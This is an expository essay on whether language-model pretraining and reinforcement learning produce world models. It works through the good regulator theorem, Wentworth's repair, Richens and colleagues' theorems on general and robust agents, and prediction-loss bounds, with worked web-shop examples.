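# Whether language-model pretraining and reinforcement learning amount to competence across many goals

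## How language models are trained, and the question this raises

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text a small piece at a time. Developers first train the network to predict how existing documents continue, then train it on examples of requests with good answers, and then let it make its own attempts and reward the ones that score well. Systems built this way now repair software, search the web and carry out tasks that run for hours. Researchers disagree about how much such a system must know about the world it acts in. Several recent mathematical results prove that an agent able to achieve many different goals, or to cope with many changes in its surroundings, must have learned a model of its environment. These results are not specifically about language models, so whether they apply depends on what kind of agent the training produces.

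### From predicting text to taking actions

An invented example helps to tell the stages apart. The owner of a web shop writes: "Orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but the site still charges for delivery. Please fix it." A line somewhere in the shop's code checks whether the total is more than 50 when it should check whether it is at least 50.

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each position in the text, the network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the sum over all positions of

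−log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

A position adds about 0.7 to the loss if the network gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. Training nudges the network's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, to reduce the total loss. The loss formula contains no term for goals or for the consequences of actions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their model's training in *Olmo 3*, and pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

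The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Given the shop owner's message, it might produce a second complaint or a colleague's reply. It might also produce the right correction, because the web has many bug reports with the fix posted underneath.

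Instruction tuning makes the answer the normal continuation. Developers collect many tasks stated in words, each with a good response, and go on training with the same loss, except that only the tokens of the response count towards it. Lambert puts the early recipe behind ChatGPT at about 10,000 such examples and a strong current set at around a million. The model now replies to the shop owner with an explanation and a corrected line of code. This is still imitation, since every training example comes with a target text and the loss pulls the model towards it token by token. (The border with pretraining has also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a stage of 100 billion tokens that came before instruction tuning proper.)

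Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model writes its own attempt, something scores it, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual version gives each answer a number r and sets the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Scoring doesn't require running the code, and a clearly explained fix for the shop would probably score higher than a curt one. Lambert points out that this set-up keeps little of ordinary reinforcement learning, since the prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers once, and the answer has no effect on what comes next.

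The score can also come from a program that, for example, checks the answer to a sum for an exact match or tests code by running it. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why* that instruction tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and rewards from a program teach judgment.

Agentic reinforcement learning extends this to tasks with many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines it as treating the model as the decision-maker in a loop of successive choices, in a changing environment that the model sees only in part. A surrounding program runs the loop, passing the model's commands to outside tools and feeding the results back as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. Given the shop's code, the model can search for the delivery rule, edit it and run the tests. If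 a test of the invoice page then fails because that page relied on the old rule, the model can read the error, make a second edit and run the tests again.

The reward for all this is often a single number at the end. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the repairing agent gets +1 if every test passes after its changes and −1 otherwise. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this all-or-nothing reward as a standard way to train software agents, but object that it treats a nearly correct repair the same as a useless one. They find that rewarding the share of tests passed doesn't easily solve the problem, because a hundred trivial tests can outweigh the one that matters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that when the outcome appears only after a long exchange, the training method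 provides no direct way to identify which step earned the reward.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a current recipe, combines eight of these stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, followed by separate stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions. Three more stages train the model as a general agent, a coding agent and a search agent, and the last uses human feedback. The range of such tasks, together with how often each occurs, is called the task distribution. Much of the argument in later sections depends on how wide this distribution is.

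How much of the finished system's ability comes from each stage is unsettled. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes, because when all the attempts in a batch fail equally, the update has no better attempt to reinforce. Verma concludes from small-budget experiments that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities but does not expand them. Lambert has long described the later stages as drawing out potential already in the base model, and the division of computing once fit that description. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. But Lambert now expects the description to fit only when reinforcement learning is light, as the leading developers devote a growing share of their computing to it.

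### Environments, policies and world models

The theorems use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on an environment. The environment has states, and a transition probability is the chance that a given action in one state leads to another. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A sensible policy turns the heater on when the room is cold. For the software agent, the environment is the shop's code and the machine that runs it. An action is an edit or a command, and a transition probability is the chance that a given edit to the current code produces a given test result.

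The thermostat has one goal built in, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes a stated goal as an input, along with the history so far, and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a faulty machine or to find an engineer and report it. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is hard, and try the repair if engineers are scarce. A language model has the outward form of such a policy, since the same network can receive "fix free delivery" or "abolish free delivery" as a request. But this form alone does not show competence, because a program that answered every request with the same useless edit would also have it.

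Here, a world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how actions will affect the system's environment. Richens and colleagues define it more precisely as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known bound on its error. They distinguish it from a representation of the environment's current state. For example, a system can know that the invoice page relies on the delivery rule without having a world model, but it needs one to predict that a certain edit to the rule will break the invoice test. Other writers use the term more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Few people doubt that language models have world models in this broad sense, so the open question is whether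 they have them in the narrower one.

Some of the theorems concern changes in the environment rather than a variety of goals. A distributional shift is a change in how the environment generates its states. Suppose the shop has always set the threshold for free delivery by the customer's country, and the manager then fixes it at 30 euros for everyone. The manager's change is an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it. A system that had learned only that German customers get free delivery at 50 euros will now be wrong, but one that had learned what the threshold depends on and what it affects can predict the consequences.

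A selection theorem is a proof that any system which passes a given test of performance must have a given internal property. The term comes from johnswentworth's essay *Selection Theorems* (2021), which proposes that researchers ask which kinds of agent get selected by natural selection, machine-learning training or profit. By contrast, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains that the classical results showed only that an agent can act as well as possible by using a model or beliefs about hidden states, and left open whether it could do equally well without them.

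### The missing step

Richens and colleagues close that gap for one kind of agent. They prove that if a goal-conditioned policy comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a rich enough set of multi-step goals (the next section gives the conditions), its choices alone determine an approximate model of the environment. The proof holds for any agent architecture and training method.

That generality is attractive, but it also means that training appears nowhere in the proof. The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at many goals, whereas developers start with a loss to lower and rewards for certain behaviour on certain data. Someone still has to show that a low loss on web text, or a long run of +1 rewards on a collection of software projects, yields near-best performance across a whole family of goals, including some that no user would think to set. johnswentworth allows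 a selection theorem to describe only what the best performers are like, and leaves it to a separate argument to show that a real selection process arrives at them.

The content of training matters as well as its amount. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent draws a distinction its goals never test. If every project in training came with tests for prices but none for delivery times, passing them would not show whether the agent can predict how an edit affects delivery times.

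Doubts about whether such theorems apply to language models also predate the theorems at issue. In a review of johnswentworth's essay, DragonGod objected that base language models are powerful systems that do not match the usual picture of an agent, so theorems only about agents might not cover them. Zhu, by contrast, observes that a written record of someone's actions and their results trains a next-token predictor in two skills at once. Given a programmer's debugging log, the model practises choosing actions when it predicts the next edit and modelling the environment when it predicts the test output that follows. But Zhu adds that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions, where a world model would be most useful.

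There are four views on whether this training produces competence across many goals. The first is that prediction is enough, because text records people pursuing many goals, and a system that predicts it well enough is already competent at many tasks. The second is that prediction is the wrong kind of training, because a system that has only matched text has never had to make anything happen. The third is that post-training supplies what pretraining lacks by giving the model goals to reach and actions with consequences. The fourth is that competence stays patchy, strong where training was dense and unreliable elsewhere, so the theorems support at most a patchy world model. Some of these views are compatible, and someone who accepts the second about base models may well accept the third about the agents that developers build from them.

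An older line of argument traces competence to the need to survive. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, which Nayebi counts among the forerunners of the current results. It holds, roughly, that regulating a system requires modelling it. Living things are regulators in this sense. An animal that fails to keep its temperature or blood sugar within limits dies, so the need to survive would explain why animals have models of their world. A language model faces no such threat. When its repair fails the tests, it receives a reward of −1 and its parameters are adjusted. If its training still selects for a world model, the cause has to be the variety of its tasks rather than a need to survive.

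## What the theorems require of an agent

### Why the good regulator theorem shows little

The good regulator theorem has the weakest content of these results, despite having the boldest title. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who builds a regulator. They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical footing, since a brain regulates for its owner's survival. Their set-up has three variables: the system's state S, which varies by chance; the regulator's action R; and the outcome Z, which S and R together determine. For a water tank, S could be the day's rainfall, R the setting of the drain, and Z the water level in the evening.

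Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as keeping the outcome as constant as possible. They measure its variation by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Suppose that on days with the same rainfall, the regulator sometimes picks different drain settings that lead to different water levels. Moving some probability from the rarer level to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state of the system. It might still choose at random between two settings with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, the regulator R is a function of the system's state S, so each amount of rain has one drain setting. They call such a regulator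 a model of the system.

The trouble is that a constant is also a function. A drain that stays open keeps the tank empty whatever the weather does. The entropy is zero and there is no randomness to remove, so no regulator could do better by this measure, and "always open" counts as a model of the rainfall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) accepts the proof as a neat result about entropy but rejects this use of the word "model". The same essay points out that a thermostat which reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would also have a perfect score. And because the regulator in the proof sees S directly, it never has to work anything out from incomplete evidence. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.)

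### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021), the johnswentworth of *Selection Theorems*, repaired the argument in two stages. In the first stage, the regulator receives data X, which may reveal only a little about S, and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data, contains everything X reveals about S. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem, and acting differently would be needless complexity. So the best simple regulator behaves as if it had computed the posterior and then thrown the data away. It could still map data directly to actions without storing a posterior anywhere.

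The second stage makes storage necessary. The regulator receives X, keeps a summary M, and then loses access to X. Information Y arrives later and determines which decision the regulator faces, and the regulator must act on M and Y alone.

Suppose a clerk at the web shop reads a year of delivery records (X), may keep only one index card of notes (M), and must later decide whether to promise a customer that tomorrow's parcel will be on time. S is whether the parcel arrives on time, and Y is the penalty for a broken promise. If the penalty is always the same, and the promise is worth making above a 90% chance of success, the card needs only a "yes" or a "no", and it can be the same whether the records imply 91% or 97%. But if the penalty can be any amount, some penalty makes the promise worthwhile at 97% and not at 91%, so the cards for those two cases must differ. The same is true of every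 other pair of percentages, so the card must record the percentage itself.

The general proof has the same two parts. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the best play is the same in every game, so a summary with no superfluous information must be the same for both. If they give different posteriors, a rich enough range of games includes at least one in which the best play differs, so an optimal summary must differ too. A blank card, the counterpart of the open drain, would lose some of these games. M therefore matches the posterior one to one, which means it contains exactly the information the data provide about the system, in any encoding.

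Wentworth lists four conditions for this:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator keeps the least that still allows optimal play.
4. For any two different posteriors, the later information can choose a game in which the best play differs.

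The fourth condition matters most for trained systems, because it is the one under which varied tasks force a system to build a model. In the comments under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader takes the training data as X, a neural network's weights as M, and a new image to classify as the later input. Another concedes that real training data may not be varied enough to make every difference matter, and expects the network to store the aspects of the world that have affected its performance so far. Wentworth agrees with this sketch, but says that each type of network would need its own careful matching of parts to variables. The first and third conditions look harder to meet, since no trained network performs perfectly and it is not obvious that a network with billions of parameters keeps only the minimum information.

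### Competence across many goals

Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent acts perfectly or that storing information carries a penalty, but they make stronger assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state at every step. For simplicity, they also assume that the agent does not choose its actions at random. A web shop would not meet the requirement that every state be reachable from every other if the agent could delete the only copy of the customer database, since no action would bring it back. Its transition probabilities would not stay fixed if people kept rewriting the software while the agent worked.

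A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable combinations of state and action, and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals in a fixed order form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal depth n. A composite goal consists of one or more sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which gives two possible sequences, each of depth three.

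The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every composite goal up to depth n,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves the goal).

If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. Because the standard is relative to the best possible agent, an agent isn't penalized when a goal is hard for every agent. But it must meet the standard for every goal, which is demanding. If it always fails at even one goal that a better agent sometimes achieves, δ is 1, and any agent would satisfy the condition.

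Theorem 1 says how much such an agent's choices reveal. Write P for a true transition probability and P̂ for the estimate that an observer can compute from the policy alone. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5, the goals have depth 50 and the failure rate is 0.1, the fraction is 0.5 / (49 × 0.9), or about 0.011, and its square root is about 0.11. The estimate of a 50% chance could then be anywhere from 39% to 61%. With goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 / (100 × 0.5) = 0.01 and the error is at most 0.1. The error bound is therefore slightly tighter for an agent that does half as well as possible on long goals than for one that does nearly as well as possible on goals half as long.

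Depth can make up for almost any amount of failure. An agent with one tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 1,001 still fixes a 50% chance to within 0.07. The price is steep, though, because halving the error takes about four times the depth. (When δ is already small and n large, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.)

An agent can meet the condition without having learned that a rare event ever happens. For example, if P is 0.01, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.5 may be off by 0.02, which is twice the true value.

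### How a first move reveals a probability

The proof tests the agent by giving it diagnostic goals. Suppose that deploying a new version of the web shop succeeds with probability P, and that the old version stays up if the deployment fails. An observer gives the agent the goal of either pressing a green button and then having at most k of ten deployments succeed, or pressing a red button and then having more than k succeed. Both options require the same ten deployments, and the agent cannot change the odds after its first press, so that press is a bet on whether more than k deployments will succeed.

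Suppose P is 0.7. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the best possible agent presses red when k = 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses green when k = 7. An observer who raises k from 0 to 10 and watches only the first press sees the agent switch from red to green at k = 7 and estimates P as 7/10.

With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may back the worse side of a bet as long as that side is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could switch one step early, at k = 6, or one step late, at k = 8. It could not switch at 5, because that would mean choosing a 15% chance over an 85% chance. The observer's estimate is therefore between 0.6 and 0.8. More deployments would narrow the range, because chance variation in the number of successes grows only with the square root of the number of deployments. But they also make the goal deeper, since each deployment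 takes two sub-goals, one to return to the starting point and deploy, and one for the result. The first press adds one more, so ten deployments make a goal of depth 21. The n − 1 in the formula comes from this count.

The varying k makes every difference in probability matter, much as the varying penalty did with the clerk's index card. But now the observer can read the probability from the agent's choices without having to look at the card.

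The agent also needs far less competence than Theorem 1 assumes. The theorem covers every composite goal up to depth n. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of pairs, about 10³⁰, that could serve as a single sub-goal. But Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only about n diagnostic goals for each transition probability. With S states and A actions there are A × S² such probabilities, so the total number of goals is on the order of n × A × S². For 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is 2,000 probabilities and about 100,000 goals.

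That number is manageable for a toy environment, but it grows with the square of the number of states, and a program with only forty on-off settings has a trillion states. The diagnostic goals are also peculiar, since nobody asks a software agent to make sure that at most seven of ten deployments succeed. Richens and colleagues think many other small sets of goals would also work, and suggest looking for simple "universal" tasks where competence would guarantee that an agent has a world model.

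### Goals that end after one step

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no information. This could mean that agents with one-step goals need no world model, or only that the proof is too weak to find one. Richens and colleagues settle the question with Theorem 2, which shows that an agent can be optimal for every myopic (one-step) goal in an environment while its policy places no limit on any transition probability.

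To be optimal for such goals, an agent needs only a list of the action most likely to reach each set of target states from each starting state. In an imaginary environment where all actions have the same effects, every action ties for best, so any list is correct, whatever those effects are. The list is therefore compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for any transition probability. The argument also works without exact ties, because mixing a small amount of the real environment into the imaginary one barely changes its probabilities while preserving all the real rankings of actions.

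An agent that knows restarting the server is more likely than clearing the cache to bring a site back will choose to restart it whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. A myopic goal compares two actions, so the agent's choice reveals only which one it ranks higher. A diagnostic goal compares an action's successes with the same action's failures, and the point at which the agent switches between them lets us estimate the action's chance of success. Theorem 2 shows that success at any number of one-step goals can't prove that an agent has a world model, though a myopic agent may still have one.

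### An experiment with agents that sometimes fail

The theorems assume an agent that comes close to the best success rate on every goal. No real agent does, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps in it, with ten agents for each length, and then applied a simplified version of the method to them.

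Whatever the length of the records, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method recovered the environment anyway. In questioning with goals of depth 50, the average error in the transition probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The average error also fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the 1/√n rate that the theorem gives for the worst case. This suggests that doing well on average over long goals may be enough, at least in a small environment. (Versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions come up in a later section.)

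Increasing the questioning depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error of the most experienced agents only from 0.034 to 0.031, probably because the rest of the error was in what the agents had learned. A larger limitation is that the researchers built these agents to estimate the transition probabilities from the records and plan with the estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent trained without a built-in model would develop one. It is still a fair test of whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour, because the questioning method did not use the agents' estimates.

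### Competence across many changes

A thermostat keeps a room warm only while its output controls a heater. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting that output to an air conditioner instead, so that the colder the room gets, the harder the thermostat drives the cooling. To keep succeeding after changes of this kind, an agent would have to track what each mechanism does.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The agent makes one decision, sometimes after observing part of the environment, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on the environment's variables. An intervention can change the environment, for instance by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it or flipping it from off to on. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one occurs with probability q and another with probability 1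 − q. The agent knows which intervention is in force but cannot retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. Regret is an amount of utility, whereas the failure rate δ in the theorem about goals is a fraction.

For almost all decision tasks of this type, an agent with zero regret under all such mixtures determines a complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including variables the agent never observes. The model includes the probabilities and which variables affect which. If the regret is small but not zero, the model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. The exceptions are tasks with finely balanced numbers, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but leaves its average exactly the same. Richens and Everitt also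 prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after an intervention.

An invented example from the web shop shows why this requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals does. Half of all days have a sale, and the site is slow on 80% of those days and on 20% of the others. Sales may be slowing the site by drawing crowds of bargain hunters, or the manager may be starting sales to win back customers annoyed by the slow site. The figures fit both explanations equally well.

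While the shop runs as usual, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether the sale influences the slowness or the reverse. It needs only the probability of each combination of sale and slowness after each of its actions. Richens and colleagues make this point with a two-variable example, X → Y, and conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They add that transition probabilities do contain some causal information, since they describe what the agent's own actions lead to.

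Now the owner bans sales. If sales were slowing the site, it will be slow on only 20% of days. If slowness was prompting the sales, the site will still be slow on 50% of days. Suppose a slow day costs the shop 10 euros unless it has rented extra servers for 4 euros. Renting pays when the chance of a slow day is above 40%, so the agent should stop renting in the first case and keep renting in the second.

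The agent's decisions can also reveal the probabilities it uses. Suppose crowds do slow the site, and an observer announces that with probability q there will be no sale, and that otherwise somebody will slow the site on purpose. The chance of a slow day is then 0.2q + (1 − q), which drops to 40% when q reaches 0.75. An observer who sees the agent stop renting at that point can calculate that the chance of a slow day without a sale is 0.2. A similar mixture with a sale forced on gives 0.8, and since the two numbers differ, sales must affect slowness. If the causation ran the other way, both would be 0.5. Regret makes the estimates less precise, as failure did before. An agent that may lose up to 1 euro a day can switch anywhere between about q = 0.63 and q = 0.88, so the estimate of 0.2 becomes a range from 0.04 to 0.31.

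Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep judging risks well without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The proof covers only decisions that, like the doctor's risk judgements, do not change the environment. Richens and Everitt say that this rules out most reinforcement learning, though they expect the result to extend to it. The proof also requires low regret under interventions on every variable, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.

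A software agent that edits code while other people change the same project doesn't exactly meet the assumptions of either theorem. The theorem about goals requires a fixed environment, though it allows actions to have consequences. The theorem about shifts allows the environment to change, but it requires that the agent's decisions not affect the environment.

### What an extracted model does not show

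Both proofs show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but they don't show where that information is stored or what the agent does with it. A huge lookup table with the right first move for every diagnostic goal would satisfy the theorem about goals. An observer could compute the transition probabilities from the table, even though it stores none of them and does no planning. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else. Levine similarly points out that the theorem about shifts doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model internally.

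The extracted model describes the real environment, which may differ from the agent's beliefs about it. The assumption of competence rules out a large difference, because an agent with badly wrong beliefs would fail too many goals. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents that may be mistaken. If the agent's choices are close to the best ones according to its own model, the same questioning recovers that model, including its errors. However, this variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

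An agent that knows its environment well could still fail the test if it plans badly. Its failure rate would then be high, and the theorem would imply nothing about what it knows. Researchers might still find that knowledge by examining the network's internal activity. The proof about goals also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't establish what an agent must learn about the parts of its environment that it cannot see.

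### What to check in a trained system

To apply these theorems to a language model, someone would have to answer the following questions about what its training produces.

- Does the system take a stated goal as input, and does its behaviour change in the right way when the goal changes?
- Do the goals take several steps? One-step goals do not require a world model, even when the system is optimal at all of them.
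- How close does the system come to the best possible success rate, and on which goals? Theorem 1 needs a limit on the worst failure among the diagnostic goals, while the 20-state experiment gives some hope that a good average is enough.
- Does the environment stay fixed, with every state in reach of every other and the whole state in view?
- For a causal model, does the system also make good decisions under many different interventions, including interventions on variables that it never observes?

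## The view that predicting text already trains many tasks

### Tasks that the web already contains

The case for this view begins with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most researchers then trained a separate system for each task, such as translating or answering questions. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that this was a major reason such systems failed on unfamiliar input. The obvious remedy was to train one system on many tasks, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17. Radford and colleagues counted each task as a single example from the range of possible tasks. Learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize, and building that many datasets by hand was impractical.

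"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, argues that ordinary text already contains examples of many tasks. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes a politician's French, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose," and then gives the English. To predict the English well, a model has to translate a little, although nobody labelled the page as a translation exercise.

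Radford and colleagues also argued more formally that performing one task amounts to estimating p(output | input), and performing many amounts to estimating p(output | input, task). Text can contain the task, input, and output in sequence, such as an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence, and the French sentence. The loss for the translation task is then the ordinary next-token loss, counted only at the French tokens. A predictor that does as well as possible at every token therefore does as well as possible at translation. The argument applies only to a perfect predictor. In preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under direct supervision.

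GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. The researchers had removed non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. The model still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it translated French into English. That beat several systems built for translation without paired examples, though the best of them scored 33.5. GPT-2 also answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model in the study. Later models scored far higher. The argument relies on the finding that scores on many tasks rose together as the models grew, with no training on any of the tasks.

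On this account, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is reading. Suppose 30% of the web pages that open with a bug report go on to give a fix, and the rest go on to more complaints. Suppose also that "Solution:" comes next on half of the pages with a fix and on 1% of the others. After the bug report alone, a good predictor puts the probability of a fix at 30%. If "Solution:" comes next, the probability rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.007), or about 96%. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that pretraining necessarily produces this sort of adaptation when the training text comes from a mixture of sources. They also show that a model's ability to pick up a task from its context depends on the whole collection of tasks in its pretraining.

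Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He claimed that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so he argued that a good enough predictor could work these out from the text. It might even extrapolate to how a person wiser than anyone real would act.

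The repaired good regulator theorem suggests why predicting text might train many tasks. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a reader applied it to neural networks trained on varied data. To the extent that later inputs can "choose many different games", the network has to store whatever those games depend on. Few datasets are as varied as the web, where predicting the rest of one page depends on delivery times and the next on contract law. But real networks don't meet all the theorem's conditions, so the argument has some force as an analogy but isn't a proof.

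### What a low loss proves

Something can be proved about prediction directly, without any theorem about goals. Suppose the shop's log shows that 70% of deployments succeeded and 30% failed, in no predictable pattern. Even a perfect predictor, which gives exactly those probabilities, has an average loss of 0.611 per result. This floor is the entropy of the true probabilities. A predictor that says 60% and 40% averages 0.632. The excess of 0.0216 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the predicted distribution Q:

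average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The entropy H(P) is the same for every predictor, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence, which reaches zero when the predictions equal the true probabilities. Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on error. For any event A concerning the next token,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

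For the deployment log, the inequality gives a bound of √0.0108, or about 0.104, and the actual error is 0.10. The inequality also holds on average over contexts, so if a model's excess loss averages ε per token, its probabilities are off by at most √(ε/2) on average.

A good predictor is therefore a model of the process that generates its text, because the loss measures how well it models that process. If the text is a log of actions and results, the predictor models the probability of each result given the preceding action. Zhu adds that the same training covers the reverse inference, from an observed change to the action that caused it. So if the log is complete and accurate, a low enough loss yields a world model in the narrow sense, provided that reading about an action teaches as much as taking it, which critics of this view deny.

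The guarantee can be weak for rare kinds of text because ε is an average over all tokens. If deployment logs make up one token in 10,000, an overall excess of 0.02 is compatible with an excess of 200 per token on the logs. Guaranteeing an average error within 10 percentage points on the logs would require an overall excess below 0.000002. Errors also add up over longer continuations, so the limit for m tokens is √(mε/2). For ε = 0.02, that limit is 0.5 at 25 tokens and 1 at 100 tokens, where it provides no information. By contrast, the theorem about goals gives narrower estimates for longer goals. Nobody can calculate a language model's excess loss on web text, because nobody knows the entropy of that text.

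Text can also misrepresent how often things happen in the world. Suppose 95% of deployments succeed, but people mostly write about the disasters, so three quarters of forum posts about deployments report a failure. The best possible predictor of forum posts then gives failure a probability of 75%. Sutskever's claim implies an answer, which is that the web also contains server logs, status pages and annual reports, and a system that predicts all of them well would benefit from separating how often deployments fail from how often people complain. In Patel's later interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he described pretraining data as the world "as projected by people onto text". Recovering the world from many such projections seems feasible for well-documented subjects. But Pinsker's inequality can't show that this happens, because it limits the error in the predictions regardless of the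 method that produced them.

### Belief states inside trained networks

Researchers can get around some of these problems by designing the source of the text themselves. One such source is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out where in the cycle the source is. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

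Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. After the digits 0, 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is 0 half the time in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 1 three times out of four in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well but would do worse on the one after it.

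Shai and colleagues cite an older theorem that a recurrent network must keep all such distinctions to predict as well as possible. A recurrent network has only a running summary of earlier text. Most language models are transformers, which can reread their context at every step, so the theorem does not show what they keep. Shai and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' internal activity. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network's activity. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text.

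Another source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. This source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-token predictions only loosely (0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token predictions. These distinctions showed up only when the researchers combined all the layers.

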